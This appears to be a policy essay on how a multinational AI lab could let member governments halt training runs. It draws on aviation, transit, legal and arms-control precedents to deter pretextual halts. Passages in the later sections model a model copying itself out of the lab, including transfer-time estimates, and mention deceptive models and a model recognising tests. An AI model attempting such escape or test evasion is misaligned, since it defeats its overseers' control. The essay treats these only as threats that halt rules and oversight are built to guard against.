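Aviation has much better data. An approach is unstable if, for instance, the aircraft is too fast, too high or not set up for landing when it descends past a certain height, often 1,000 feet. Airlines generally require pilots to go around (climb away and try again) when this happens. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, found that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022) gives the same figure for the US between 2015 and 2018. Even when an approach was egregiously unstable, pilots went around only 16% of the time.

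Fear of punishment explains little of this. The Flight Safety Foundation project surveyed 2,340 pilots, grouped into four categories by recent experience. In each group, between 3% and 7% said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while between 43% and 50% said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Formal penalties therefore favoured going around, though many pilots did not expect a reprimand for either choice. Pilots also reported very little company pressure to land.

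Some of the pilots had recently made both a go-around and an unstable landing. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to recall the last time they had done one or the other.

| Average rating | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Peer or professional pressure to land influenced me (1 to 4) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
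| Company pressure to land influenced me (1 to 4) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| I should not have made that decision (1 to 6) | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The two groups of pilots differed by far the most in how dangerous the approach seemed when they made the decision. Random assignment rules out bolder pilots in one group as the cause, but the flights also differed. Pilots who recalled a go-around reported wind shear and poor visibility more often. Memory may also have contributed, since pilots who landed safely have reason to remember the danger as small.

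Pilots also thought the rule was unrealistic, with some justification. Many believed they could correct their speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet, and about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Part of the 97% therefore reflects a rule that covers too many harmless approaches, and Blajev and Curtis proposed narrower criteria. The 16% figure is more worrying because it concerns the worst approaches. Members of a shared lab might learn to ignore an agreed danger threshold if harmless runs kept crossing it.

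Managers did little to change the habit. Only 32% of the 128 managers surveyed said they knew how often the industry's pilots followed the rule, and their estimates averaged 20%. But a couple of airlines told the project that their pilots went around nearly every time they should. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found wide variation between airlines and called for research into whether training, culture or something else explained it.

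Blajev and Curtis recommend no-fault policies, under which pilots don't get into trouble for going around. Such policies may not change much if so few pilots expect trouble in the first place. AIN's *No Harm, No Foul, Just Go-around* (2018), an aviation magazine column, complained that landing accidents continued at an alarming rate despite these policies, but accidents might have been more common without them.

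Blajev and Curtis expected more from automatic warnings, which tell pilots that an approach is unstable, so nobody has to interpret the instruments or contradict a senior colleague. They predicted that such systems could be the single most effective way to improve go-around decisions. In 2025 a Honeywell representative estimated that about a quarter of the world's airline fleet had some version of the company's runway-warning system (AIN, 2025). That estimate doesn't measure whether pilots now go around more often.

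Blajev and Curtis also recommend that one pilot state aloud on every approach whether the aircraft is stable, because silence can mean that all is well, that nobody noticed a problem, or that a junior pilot was afraid to speak. With very little effort, a shared lab could similarly require scientists from every member to record either "continue" or "concern" at each major save. Raising a concern would then be an ordinary part of the job, and auditors would have a record of who had noticed what.

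### Pranks and needless alarms

Needless stops also do harm. An escalator that stops abruptly can throw people off balance, and Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its emergency buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. Perez reports that the authority ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled to death when clothing caught in an escalator.

In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Two of them briefly tried to pull him free, so fear of getting involved does not fully explain why they didn't press the button. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within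 about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to measure the campaign's effect, and riders may have learned as much from news of the first death as from the campaign.

London's railway byelaws forbid passengers to stop an escalator except in an emergency, or to activate an alarm "without reasonable cause", and passengers who break these rules can be fined. This wording protects people who make an honest mistake. A shared lab that fined only abuse would protect them too. Britain has long punished misuse of train alarms, but fines have not ended it. The train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the fines, or how many frightened passengers didn't use an alarm because they feared a fine.

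Railways have also made false alarms less disruptive. On modern British trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. Like the andon cord, this design separates the warning from the stop, but it works only if passengers know someone has heard them. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A shared lab should therefore acknowledge every concern within an hour and name the person investigating it.

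In an oil refinery, a sudden shutdown can itself cause a disaster. Since 2017, California has required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge can order one. A shared lab has less reason to separate these powers, because a halted run keeps its saved state.

### From workers to governments

The evidence varies in quality, and only some of it concerns penalties.

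| Evidence | Type | Main obstacle to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Ford | Comparison of two plants | Mistrust of managers |
| Stop-work surveys and focus groups | People's own accounts | Other people's reactions, and fear of retaliation or job loss |
| Water-utility crews | Direct observation | No other way to finish the job |
| Deepwater Horizon | Case study | A warning explained away, with time pressure and possibly fear |
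| Unstable approaches | Flight data and a pilot survey | Habit, low sense of risk and peers |
| Boston escalator | Two incidents | Probably failure to notice or think of the button |

None of these studies measured how changing a penalty affects the number of justified stops people make. The chilling effect is plausible, but a $50 million fine could discourage more or fewer honest halts than the earlier thresholds suggest. The pilot data are firmer evidence that removing penalties will not by itself produce enough halts.

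AI incidents so far provide little evidence about people's reluctance to stop a system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 cases of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, Perez checked whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing. In a shared lab, a unilateral halt right would give a government the authority and a working switch would give it the capacity, so its willingness to use them would matter more.

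A state can't be fired as a worker can, and a ministry has hours to think where a pilot has seconds. But unlike most workers who stop a job, a state that halts a training run may have to defend the decision to an ally that supplies its weapons, a finance ministry that wants a return on its investment, or voters who have never heard of the run.

Aircraft groundings give some idea of how governments behave when a stop is expensive. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator did so on 12 March. The US, where Boeing is based, followed on 13 March. Its regulator was the last of the main aviation regulators to act, as Perez notes. American officials said they had been waiting for evidence that linked the two crashes, and that may fully explain the delay. But a government with a large stake in a product also has more reason to wait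 for better evidence. In the Forethought plan, the US would have by far the largest stake in the lab.

Other governments can discourage honest reporting without imposing a formal penalty. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa reported the omicron variant of covid, and within days many countries restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for detecting the variant quickly. A shared lab's treaty could forbid members from restricting trade or aid in response to a halt, although members could always give another reason for the restrictions.

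Fear of blame can also push governments to stop too readily. In March 2021 Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's covid vaccine because of reports of blood clots, and Germany, France and Italy followed within four days. The EU's medicines regulator then concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. A minister who let vaccinations continue could expect blame for the next death, and each suspension made another easier to defend. A training run is far less visible than a vaccination campaign, so a government will usually face less blame for letting one continue, at least until an accident happens.

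The lesson about habit probably applies best to a shared lab. A short-haul pilot goes around only once or twice a year, and Blajev and Curtis treat this lack of practice as a danger in itself. Governments would have even less practice at halting runs, so the lab could hold regular drills in which members take turns stopping a run for an hour. At $10 million a day, each drill would cost about $420,000, or less if combined with maintenance.

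## Legal tests for an abusive halt

A treaty that penalises abusive halts must define abuse in terms that auditors can apply to a government. International law already has a doctrine of abuse of rights for states that act within the letter of a right but against its purpose. Company law deals with a similar problem when a shareholder misuses a veto.

### Within the letter, against the purpose

*Abuse of Rights* (Kiss, 2006) distinguishes three forms of abuse. In the first, a state uses its right in a way that prevents another state from using its own, for instance by taking too much water from a shared river. In the second, a state deliberately uses a right for a purpose other than the intended one, which is called misuse of power (*détournement de pouvoir*). In the third, a state uses a right arbitrarily and injures others, even without bad faith. A pretextual halt is a misuse of power because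 the member has the right to stop a run to prevent harm but uses it for another purpose, for example to win a tariff cut.

The doctrine has several sources in treaty law. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 300 of the law of the sea convention, reproduced in the United Nations' *General Provisions*, also requires states to exercise their rights "in a manner which would not constitute an abuse of right", but it does not define abuse.

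Kiss finds the clearest judicial statement of the rule against abusing a right in US-Shrimp (1998). The US had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation, but ruled against the way the US applied it. The US had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the Asian exporters that brought the case. The Appellate Body held that a state must exercise a treaty right reasonably, and that abusing it violates both the treaty and the rights of the other members.

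### A separate rule or a part of good faith

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on abuse of rights is a separate rule. Kiss reports that some consider it just an application of good faith or reasonableness, while others accept it as a general principle because many national legal systems have it. According to Basaran, Judge Sebutinde of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) called abuse of rights "a controversial claim".

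The disagreement can decide cases. *Exercising Discretion Against the General Interest* (Lo Giacco, 2024) describes the M/V Louisa case of 2013, in which the law of the sea tribunal declined jurisdiction because Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had relied on Article 300 without showing that Spain had abused any particular right under the convention. Ukraine similarly argued at the ICJ in 2024 that Russia had abused the Genocide Convention by inventing a genocide as a pretext for its invasion. The court replied that invoking the convention abusively would not by itself breach it.

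A shared lab's treaty should make an abusive halt a breach in its own right, instead of relying on a general promise of good faith. CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) did something similar for vetoes, which governments could use against some candidates for the community's executive. A government could veto two people when a single post was being filled, or four in a larger round. Any other government could challenge further vetoes in the community's court, which could annul them as abusive. A shared lab should not exempt any halts from challenge in this way, because even one pretextual halt can be profitable.

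### Comparing a programme with its stated aim

Japan killed whales in the Antarctic under a treaty clause that lets governments issue permits "for purposes of scientific research". Australia argued that this was commercial whaling under another name. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled for Australia by twelve votes to four, without finding that Japan had lied.

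The court did not judge whether Japan's research goals were worthwhile. It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for achieving them, and found several mismatches:

- Japan planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, and its minke catch fell from 853 to 103, yet it never revised its goals or targets.
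- It said it could get meaningful results from much smaller catches, which suggested that the targets were too high.
- The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether methods that spare the whales could replace some of the killing.
- The programme had no end date. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's goals.

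Auditors could make the same comparison for a halt. If a member says it needs 14 days for five experiments and runs none of them, its conduct does not fit its stated reason. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objected that reviewing a research plan was a job for the whaling commission's scientists, not for judges. A shared lab can meet this objection by having its technical panel assess the science and give its findings to the auditors to use.

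### When a state pleads security

Courts have been more cautious with national security. In 2004 Djibouti asked France for its file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty let either country refuse if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests, but required it to give reasons. France's ambassador replied only that France was not in a position to comply.

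The International Court of Justice (2008) held that even such a wide discretion is subject to good faith, so France's reasons had to be among those the treaty allowed. France met this test because the investigating judge had written that the file contained intelligence documents. But France had breached its duty to give Djibouti those reasons. The court added that citing the security clause alone would not have been enough, since a brief explanation lets a state show its good faith and may help the other side change its request. France's refusal was still valid, because nothing in the treaty made the right to refuse depend on giving reasons. A shared lab's treaty should specify in advance whether a halt without reasons remains valid, for instance by ending a halt if the member files no day 3 statement.

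In *Declaration of Judge Keith* (2008), Judge Kenneth Keith agreed with the outcome but would have examined France's refusal more closely. He noted that the file ran to 35 volumes and the sensitive documents to about 50 pages. The investigating judge never explained why France could not hand over the rest. She had also complained about Djibouti's conduct, which had nothing to do with French security. Keith argued that a court can ask whether a state used a power for its proper purpose without second-guessing the state's view of its own security. Auditors could likewise ask why a member stopped a whole run over one set of hacking exercises, without deciding how dangerous those exercises were.

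The WTO's rules let a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a war or other international emergency. The first ruling on this exception came in Ukraine's challenge to Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that each government was the sole judge of its own security (case extracts in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025).

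The panel disagreed in April 2019, but Russia still won. The panel decided for itself that an emergency existed, but it left Russia to define its own security interests in good faith and required only that the measures not be implausible as protection for them. It also expected a government to explain itself more fully the less its emergency resembled a war. Relations between Russia and Ukraine were close enough to war that Russia had to explain very little. The test does not require anyone to separate security from commercial motives. *Separating the political from the economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) later tried to do so for Russia's measures.

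Some security claims fail even a test this weak. Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar in 2017. In 2020, another WTO panel accepted that security could explain why a Qatari broadcaster could not hire Saudi lawyers, but it saw no connection between security and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate service selling the broadcaster's programmes.

The losing governments did not accept these rulings. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, so the ruling never took effect. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency serious enough to justify them. The US replied that the WTO has no authority to review a member's national security decisions, appealed to the same body and kept the tariffs.

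### Vetoes inside companies

A member of a shared lab is also a part-owner, and courts have long dealt with part-owners who can block a company's decisions. In Smith v. Atlantic Properties (1981), four people each owned a quarter of a Massachusetts property company. Decisions needed 80% of the votes, so any one owner could block them. One of them, Louis Wolfson, who had asked for this rule, refused for years to approve dividends and said the company should spend the money on repairs. The company had to pay penalty taxes, which American law imposes on companies that hoard profits without a business reason.

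The trial judge found that Wolfson had acted more out of dislike for the other owners and a wish to lower his own taxes than out of concern for the buildings. The appeals court held that, whatever his motives, he had recklessly exposed the company to the penalties, and that a veto can give a minority owner the responsibilities of a controlling one. He had to reimburse the company. Other courts are more lenient. Those in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, generally let minority shareholders vote in their own interest.

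French courts call the same problem abuse of minority. Under a definition from 1992, a minority shareholder abuses its position if it blocks something essential to the company with the sole aim of favouring itself at the others' expense. In the Flandin case of 1993, minority shareholders stayed away from a vote on raising a company's capital, and the increase could not pass without them. An appeals court declared the increase adopted. France's highest civil court overturned this because judges may not take a company's decisions for it. Judges may instead appoint a proxy to attend a new meeting and vote on behalf of the absent shareholders. The proxy must vote in the company's interest without harming those shareholders' legitimate interests.

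If a halt over a listed danger continued until six members voted to lift it, a member that had called the halt abusively could refuse to vote on ending it. A proxy could then vote in that member's place. The treaty should allow this only after auditors have found abuse. Otherwise, a majority that wanted to race could ask for proxies to replace honest opponents.

### A test for halts

These cases suggest five comparisons for auditors to make.

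| Factor | Sign of abuse | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between reason and measure | The halt is wider or longer than the stated danger requires, or the member never runs the experiments it asked for | The lab withheld access, or could not stop only part of the run |
| National AI policy | The member keeps training a similar model at home after the same result | Its own model is much weaker |
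| Timing | The halt begins within a week of a deadline in an unrelated dispute | The alarming result really did appear that week |
| Demands | The member asks for something that would not reduce the danger | An official spoke without authority |
| Acceptance of tests | The member rejects every test that could end the halt | The model may recognise the test |

The demands a party makes when it halts work are probably the strongest evidence of abuse. Lo Giacco notes that the European Court of Human Rights infers hidden motives from circumstances, as when a government detains businessmen until they sell their companies. In Gusinskiy v. Russia (2004), the authorities had jailed a media owner on fraud charges. The contract for selling his company had an annex, endorsed by a minister, that promised to drop the prosecution. In a shared lab, a party could legitimately use a halt to demand better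 containment of the model, but not a larger share of revenue.

Timing is weaker evidence, because governments are nearly always arguing about something. If half of honest halts and 90% of pretextual ones happened during some dispute, that timing would multiply the odds of pretext by only 1.8. The table therefore counts only halts close to a deadline.

Auditors should find abuse only when a halt shows both poor fit and some of the other four signs. Poor fit alone can result from fear or bad planning, in which case the other members can end the halt without fining the member that called it.

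Suppose that 30% of honest halts and 80% of pretextual ones fit their stated reasons poorly, and that each of the other signs appears independently in 20% of honest halts and 60% of pretextual ones. If the government carefully hides its motives, the 60% falls to 40%. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier models.

| Other signs required | Honest halts found abusive | Pretextual halts found abusive | Pretextual halts by a careful government |
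|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 78% | 70% |
| 2 | 5% | 66% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 38% | 14% |

Even against a careful government, requiring two signs keeps the chance of detection above 26%, the minimum needed for the earlier $50 million fine to deter a 7-day pretextual halt, but requiring three signs does not. But real signs would not be independent. A government in a trade dispute is more likely both to halt near a deadline and to make demands, so two signs may be weaker evidence than they appear in the table.

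### Mixed motives

Legal systems treat mixed motives in at least three ways. Under French company law, conduct is abusive only if self-interest was its sole aim. Under a predominant-motive test, the outcome depends on which reason weighed more. In the whaling case, the ICJ accepted that officials may have other motives but held that the research goals alone had to justify the programme. Japan could sell the meat, for example, but could not raise money by killing more whales than its research needed.

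The rules produce different results for the earlier member with mixed motives. That member valued a week's delay at $21 million and, assuming a 0.5% danger, the added safety at $10 million. If the danger were 0.2%, it would value the safety at only $4 million, less than its $7.8 million share of the idle cost.

| Rule | 0.5% danger | 0.2% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sole aim | Not abusive | Not abusive |
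| Predominant motive | Abusive | Abusive |
| Safety alone must justify the halt | Not abusive | Abusive |

The whaling rule suits a shared lab best. At 0.5%, the halt leaves the nine members better off on average, so punishing it would protect nobody. The sole-aim rule would excuse any member with a trace of real concern, which almost every government could show.

Auditors would have to ask whether a member with no stake in delay would have stopped the run as widely and for as long. They could look at how members outside the dispute voted on the halt, but those votes are imperfect evidence because these members may want to stay on good terms with either side.

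A motive can also change during a halt. In Merabishvili v. Georgia (2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the original arrest of a former prime minister. But seven months later, officials secretly took him from his cell at night and questioned him about a predecessor's death and the former president's bank accounts. The court held, by nine votes to eight, that by then the main purpose of his detention was to get information from him. The court uses a predominant-purpose test, but auditors applying the whaling rule could also judge each part of a halt separately.

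### The test applied

In a clear case of abuse, one of the nine members halts a run in the last week of talks on the lab's permanent terms. It cites a general paper on deceptive models and a three-month-old test score, while its own national lab keeps training an equally strong model with the same score. Its ambassador tells two other members that the halt could end if its share of revenue rose. It rejects the panel's two-day test without proposing another, and withdraws the halt when the others agree to pay. All five factors point to abuse. Some of the member's ministers may have been worried about the run, but a larger share of revenue did not make the model safer.

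In a mixed case, a model's score on a test of chemical-weapons knowledge doubles in a week, and a member halts the run five days before a deadline in its tariff dispute with the largest member. The halting member's national lab paused a similar model after such a jump last year. The technical panel finds the concern plausible, two other members extend the halt to day 14, and the halting member accepts a two-day test. On day 9, its trade minister remarks to a counterpart that a tariff cut would make the halt easier to lift. On day 10, the test shows that a scoring fault caused the jump. Instead of withdrawing the halt, the member asks for a three-week study of every dangerous ability the model might have. The halt lapses on day 14.

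The first ten days were not abusive, because the score alone justified them. After the test, the member no longer had a reason that fitted the halt, and both the timing and the minister's remark counted against it. Auditors should find abuse only for the last four days, which wasted $40 million. The member could still rebut the finding with internal papers showing, for example, that its scientists had asked for the wider study before the minister spoke. If it had withdrawn the halt on day 10, the remark would have been embarrassing but would not have made the halt abusive.

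### Finding abuse without finding bad faith

The main objection to any legal test is that international courts almost never find that a state acted in bad faith. The ICJ's predecessor held in 1926 that a court cannot presume abuse and that the accuser must prove it. In a case between Iran and the United States, the ICJ asked for "compelling evidence" that a state was using its rights for the wrong purpose. Lo Giacco calls proof of bad faith an almost insurmountable obstacle at the ICJ and suggests that the court is uncomfortable judging the motives of states whose consent it depends on. Basaran also reports the objection that law becomes unreliable if judges second-guess a state's rights by examining its motives.

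An objective test avoids much of this difficulty. Japan lost the whaling case because its catches did not fit its research goals, and the judges did not have to decide what its officials privately wanted. Auditors could similarly use records to establish that a member demanded money, refused every test and kept training at home. The test would also be more predictable than a search for motives, since a government could read the five factors before ordering a halt.

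Auditors may still hesitate to call a powerful member's halt abusive. A government can learn the factors and avoid them by making its demands orally and accepting a test it expects to be slow. A state that loses may also reject the process altogether. Japan changed the terms on which it accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in 2015 to exclude disputes over living marine resources, and left the whaling commission in 2019. A shared lab's treaty could bar a member that refuses an audit from ordering another halt alone until it cooperates.

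## Checking a halt before it starts or penalising it afterwards

When auditors find abuse after a halt, the lab has already lost days of work, and the auditors have to accuse a government. If reviewers had to approve each halt before it took effect, many halts called on a pretext would never start, and nobody would need to punish them. But the run would continue while the reviewers decided.

### Shavell's four factors

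Accident law involves a similar choice. A regulator can require a factory to take precautions before it opens, or a court can make the owner pay for any harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the offender can pay for all the harm, whether the offender might escape a claim, and what each system costs to run.

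A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three into a model. Someone who might cause an accident chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm, y is the most the person can pay, and q is the chance of facing a claim. If y is less than h, or q is less than 1, the person takes too little care. A regulator can avoid this by requiring care directly. But it cannot see each person's circumstances, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is right only for the average case.

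In a shared lab, care means examining the evidence before ordering a halt, and harm means the losses a needless halt causes the other members. The halting member knows its own motive and intelligence reports, while reviewers know neither on the first day. This favours penalties afterwards. The lab's managers may know something the member does not, for example that a scientist deliberately set up the alarming test, but they can explain this just as well while the run is stopped.

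Another reason to favour penalties is that the founders could pay them. In the earlier model, a needless 7-day halt costs the other eight members about $62 million, which any of the nine founders could afford, especially from a bond deposited in advance. But money would not restore the lab's lead over its competitors.

A more serious problem is that an abusive member could escape the penalty. If the member had to repay the full $62 million, auditors would need to catch at least 21% of pretextual halts to make them unprofitable. The legal test proposed earlier caught 42% of pretextual halts by careful governments, but that figure is based on invented numbers.

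A checking body's running costs would be small compared with the idle cost. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects sites around the world, has an annual budget of €83 million, or about nine days of idle cost for the lab. Keeping a checking body funded may be harder. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of that budget in November, largely because the US had not paid. If halts needed such a body's approval, a large member could weaken everyone's halt right by withholding its contribution.

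Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need regulation. A frontier AI training run may be such a hazard, but a needless halt has more in common with an ordinary accident, because it costs tens of millions of dollars and everyone knows who ordered it. Shavell's reasoning therefore suggests that the lab should check training runs before they start and deal with most bad halts afterwards.

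### Two inspection treaties

Arms-control negotiators have had to decide how easily one government can send inspectors into another's territory. Inspections can expose cheating, but a government could also use them to spy on or embarrass a rival.

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's director-general checks that the request contains the required information, helps the requesting state complete it if necessary, and starts preparations. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 states) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state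 to be inspected takes part in the decision. After the inspection, the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, considers whether that state should pay some of the costs.

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires approval before an inspection can start. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for the inspection within 96 hours of the request, under Article IV, paragraph 46 (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an American article-by-article analysis of the treaty, describes this as a compromise. Some negotiators wanted a "red light" system, in which inspections would go ahead unless the council voted against them. Others wanted a "green light" system that required a vote in favour, and some of them wanted a two-thirds majority, which would have meant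 34 votes. Two-thirds is the council's usual rule for important decisions, according to the treaty text published by CTBTO, the test ban organisation.

The negotiators also disagreed about whether the accused state should have to explain itself before the council could decide. Waiting for an explanation could have caused long delays, and some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly. In the final text, the accused state has 72 hours to explain, and the council must vote by the 96-hour deadline whether or not the state has answered.

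Under paragraph 67, if the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to penalise the requesting state. It can make that state pay for the preparations, and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does not act | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
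| Votes | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| The two states concerned | Take no part in the decision | May speak but not vote |
| Possible penalties for abuse | Part of the inspection's cost | Cost of preparations, loss of the right to request inspections, loss of a council seat |

The test ban treaty's penalties are untested because it is not in force. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first, and several, including the US and China, have not. India, another listed state, was one of three countries to vote against the treaty at the United Nations in September 1996 (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). Nobody can tell yet whether the threat of losing a council seat would discourage abusive requests, honest ones or both.

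In a lab with nine members, stopping a halt would take seven votes under the chemical weapons rule, and starting one would take about five under the test ban rule. The halting member would not vote under either rule. The table uses the invented probabilities from earlier, which give each other member a 0.4 chance of supporting an honest but unproven halt and a 0.2 chance of supporting a pretextual one.

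| Rule | Honest but unproven halts that go ahead | Pretextual halts that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes to stop | 89% | 50% |
| Five votes to start | 17% | 1% |

The green-light rule would prevent nearly all pretextual halts, but also five out of six honest ones. The red-light rule would probably let through more halts of both kinds than the table shows, because a member may doubt a halt without considering it frivolous.

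### A right that nobody has used

*The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha 2021) found that no government had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. No later request is known. In July 2025, the OPCW was still reporting on its readiness to carry one out (OPCW 2025).

Governments' fear of being found to have abused the right probably explains little of this. The only penalty named in the convention is paying a share of the costs, and some governments had strong grounds for a request. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, in which a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building, killing about 43 people. No government requested an inspection after that attack, though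 a request would hardly have looked frivolous.

Political risk is a more likely reason that governments haven't requested an inspection. A government that requests one publicly accuses another, which can claim to be innocent if the inspectors find nothing. Bertha adds that the stakes rise the longer the right goes unused. The first inspection would attract enormous attention, and an inconclusive result could discredit the whole procedure.

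Governments also use easier alternatives to a challenge inspection. For Syria, Bertha describes how they set up special investigations outside the convention's own procedures. In November 2026, the OPCW's council was examining allegations that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Some states had asked for an explanation under Article IX, and the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help with an investigation, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Article IX gives a state 10 days to answer such a request. Governments may prefer these alternatives because a challenge inspection is so confrontational, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

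The right may also deter some violations without anyone using it, although it did not prevent the attacks in Syria. Nobody has made a request, so the convention provides no evidence on whether a 12-hour screen and a later review stop abuse.

A halt right could likewise become harder to use the longer it goes unused. The regular drills proposed earlier may not be enough to prevent this, since the OPCW has held many mock inspections without any government requesting a real one. However, mock inspections mainly train the inspectors, whereas in the lab's drills the governments themselves would order the stop. Members that can raise a formal concern will also tend to do that instead of ordering a halt, which is sensible if the danger grows slowly but not if a model is about to escape.

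### What a prior check would cost

The time reviewers can safely take depends on how fast the danger develops. Nobody has measured how quickly a model could copy itself out of a lab or how steadily a dangerous ability grows, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a member's concern is justified, and that a disaster would cost the nine members $18 billion, or $2 billion each as before. If the danger is a model copying itself out of the lab, assume it has a 50% chance of succeeding in any 24 hours. The chance that it escapes during a check of t days is then 1 − 0.5^t. If the danger is a slow rise in a risky capability, such as hacking, assume the daily chance of a disaster starts at zero and grows by 0.01 percentage points a day. The total chance over t days is then about 0.005% × t².

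The run continues during a prior check, so the lab saves the idle cost but stays exposed to the danger.

| Length of prior check | Idle cost saved | Expected loss if the model may copy itself out | Expected loss if a capability rises slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $5m | $53m | $2,000 |
| 3 days | $30m | $158m | $80,000 |
| 14 days | $140m | $180m | $1.8m |

If the model may be copying itself, each of these checks costs more than it saves. Even a 12-hour check is worth it only if the chance of danger is below about 0.1%. If the model took a week rather than a day to reach a 50% chance of escaping, a 12-hour check would still cost about $9 million and a 3-day check $46 million, while the 14-day check would roughly break even.

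A copy could also leave faster than the example assumes. At 100 megabytes a second, a 4-terabyte saved version takes about 11 hours to send, so a 12-hour check could end just after the transfer did, too late for a halt to stop it.

For the slow rise, checking first does much less harm. A 14-day check would do more good than harm unless the chance of danger was above about 80%. If the reviewers found that the member was right, the lab could go back to a checkpoint from before the check and lose two weeks of training. The main weakness of this estimate is that abilities may not rise steadily. During a long check, the lab should therefore repeat the relevant test at every checkpoint and stop the run if the score passes a level agreed beforehand.

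A single waiting period for all halts would have the same fault as Shavell's uniform standard, since it would be far too long for an escaping model and needlessly short for a slow trend. But if urgent halts skipped the check, a member acting on a pretext would call every danger urgent. The treaty could require the member to explain in the hour 0 notice why the danger cannot wait, so that auditors could check that explanation too.

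Milder measures can give reviewers more time to check a halt before it starts. Cutting a site's outside connections, for example, would make it harder for the model to copy itself, though it would not stop a staff member from carrying out a stolen drive. The lab should also lock its logs as soon as a member raises a concern, because checking first gives anyone with something to hide time to delete them.

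### Halting first and screening within hours

A shared lab could combine the two approaches by letting halts take effect at once, cancelling clearly baseless ones within 12 hours, and auditing the rest afterwards. The chemical weapons rule is a good model for the 12-hour screen, except that inspectors are still preparing during that time, whereas the lab's chips would already be stopped. A screen that took the full 12 hours would therefore cost about $5 million in idle time.

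An official on duty would check that the hour 0 notice was complete and, if it was not, help the member fix it, as the OPCW does. If the notice still looked empty, or repeated the facts of a halt that had already lapsed, the other members could end the halt with seven of their eight votes. Otherwise, the halt would continue to the usual confirmation vote. A notice based on sealed evidence should pass, because the ombudsperson has until day 3 to read the file.

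Each member should have one vote when members screen a halt. If votes were weighted by equity, as in the Forethought plan, the US would hold 52%, and the other members could not reach the three-quarters needed to reject a halt without it. The US could therefore protect any ally's halt, even a groundless one.

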